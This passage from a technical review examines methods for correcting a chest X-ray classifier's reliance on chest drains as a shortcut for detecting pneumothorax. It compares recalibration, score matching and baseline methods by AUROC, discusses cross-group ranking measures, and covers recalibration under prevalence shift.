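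The baselines included CDAN, deep feature reweighting and Just Train Twice. CDAN trains a network's features so that a second network cannot predict the group from them. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer. Just Train Twice trains a second model with more weight on the examples that a first model got wrong. The table shows AUROCs. "Score matching" is a variant of the penalty.

| Data and network | Method | Aligned | Misaligned |
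|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, DenseNet | ERM | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| | ERM, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| | CDAN | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| | Deep feature reweighting | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| CheXpert, MedSigLIP | ERM | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| | ERM, recalibrated | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| | Score matching | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| | Deep feature reweighting | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| CheXpert, MedImageInsight | ERM | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| | ERM, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.90 |
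| | Score matching | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| | Deep feature reweighting | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| SIIM-ACR, DenseNet | ERM | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| | ERM, recalibrated | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| | Score matching | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Recalibration, the method that needs the least computation, raised the DenseNet's misaligned AUROC on CheXpert from 0.23 to 0.73 without changing the network's weights. The researchers conclude that the shortcut damages the final classification step and leaves the features usable. The result shows that the network had learned something about lungs, but a comparison with a network trained on balanced data would be needed to tell whether it had learned as much as it would have without drains to rely on.

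Performance on aligned cases falls from 0.995 to 0.73 because most of the earlier success came from the drain, so the fall is not a defect of the method. In the worked example, the adjustment changes the AUROC from 1 to 0.70 on aligned cases and from 0 to 0.70 on misaligned cases.

The two figures should match whenever scores for each label have the same distribution in both groups. They match for the DenseNet on CheXpert, but not elsewhere. Recalibration seems to have corrected too much with the frozen models, leaving the misaligned AUROC higher by 0.16 or more, and too little on SIIM-ACR. Treatment may explain part of this. A drain lets the lung expand again, so a pneumothorax may look milder with a drain than without one, and the evidence visible in the lungs would then differ between the groups.

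The researchers state that both methods substantially outperform all baselines. The misaligned AUROC supports this on the frozen models, but on the CheXpert DenseNet, recalibration beat CDAN by only 0.04 on aligned and 0.05 on misaligned cases, while CDAN's results varied by 0.06 to 0.07. The test sets had just 100 images. If half were positive, an AUROC of 0.73 would have a standard error of about 0.05 from sampling alone.

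### What a misaligned AUROC can measure

The aligned and misaligned AUROCs compare patients across groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced this kind of measure for risk scores such as those used in bail decisions. Their model of reoffending had similar AUCs within each group, 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white ones. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. When the races were exchanged, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81% of the time.

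They also showed that the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the comparisons within and between groups. In the drain example, 56% of the comparisons between a sick and a healthy patient are aligned, 6% are misaligned, and the rest are within a group. The adjustment lowers the ERM model's overall AUROC from 0.825 to 0.70, so an engineer with only an ordinary test set would reject it.

Recalibration by group does not change how patients are ranked within a group. It therefore brings no benefit if a hospital uses the model only to find untreated pneumothoraces among patients without a drain, the patients Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worried about, despite the rise from 0.23 to 0.73. Recalibration helps when the hospital ranks all patients in one queue or applies one cut-off to everybody. With a cut-off of 0.5, the ERM model in the example misses every sick patient without a drain, while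 the adjusted model finds 70% of them. Lowering the cut-off for patients without drains would have had the same effect.

Recalibration also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, whereas the score-matching penalty needs that information only in training. If a drain goes unnoticed in the example, the prediction for a patient with a drain and no line rises from 0.563 to 0.79 instead of falling to 0.30. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) shows five images that stood out in an analysis of two X-ray collections. An automatic labeller had marked three of them "no drain", although each contained one. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such labels need checking.

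AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) warns that it can overstate a model's reliability when calibration is imperfect or conditions change. A method based on calibration theory should also be tested for calibration, for instance by measuring the ECE for patients with and without drains at a hospital where the relation between drains and the disease is different.

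### Recalibrating to a new prevalence

Someone at such a hospital has to supply the new prevalences. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) studied the simpler problem of a single group whose prevalence changes in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. Their method reweights the labelled calibration data to resemble the new population. If the share of sick patients will fall from 50% to 5%, each sick patient counts 0.1 times and each healthy one 1.9 times. The method then fits a single temperature and a constant for each class. The constants are needed because a temperature alone cannot systematically shift probability from one class to another.

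Unlike temperature scaling, this recalibration kept the calibration error close to zero on 30 medical imaging tasks, even when one class was ten times as common as another. Decisions based on the recalibrated scores had 25% lower loss on average than decisions made without recalibration. Godau and colleagues changed the prevalence by resampling their test images, so sick and healthy patients looked the same as before, and they supplied either the true prevalence or a slightly inaccurate one.

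When the new prevalence is unknown, expectation-maximisation (EM) can estimate it from unlabelled data. EM starts with the old prevalence, adjusts every probability with the formula above, averages the results to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (October 2026), Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem tested EM on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. Jev has no training prevalence for a new task, so they started from its average prediction on earlier data.

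| Data with shifted class frequencies | ECE, no correction | ECE, EM without labels | ECE, labelled recalibration, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.071 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.107 | 0.089 | – |

EM helped a little on these two datasets and made no significant difference on three others. Labelled examples from before the shift helped much more, because most of Jev's error predated the change in class frequencies. Starting EM from the true earlier class frequencies raised the ECE on financial sentiment to 0.172, because EM then treats the model's bias towards certain answers as a change in the population. For the drain method, this suggests that careful calibration in each group matters at least as much as the final adjustment.

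These tests again resampled the data, which is the best case for EM. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested EM on microscope images from an unfamiliar scanner, where both the cells' appearance and the share that were dividing changed. With EM, the F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that were right, fell from 0.725 to 0.552 for one network and from 0.765 to 0.671 for another. The new scanner had already distorted how often the networks predicted "dividing", and EM treated this distortion as a change in prevalence and amplified it.

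Estimates can also fail because hospitals label differently. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) found that when one centre's labelling standard did not include a class, estimates from unlabelled predictions did not reveal that the class was missing, and correcting for it required the centre's documentation.

An engineer with reliable unlabelled data can still use the drain as a feature. In *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) adjust a model's predictions to the relation between the label and the unstable features at each new site, much as Stable Feature Boosting does with colour. For drains, that would mean estimating the prevalence of pneumothorax with and without a drain at the new hospital and using the two estimates in place of 0.5.
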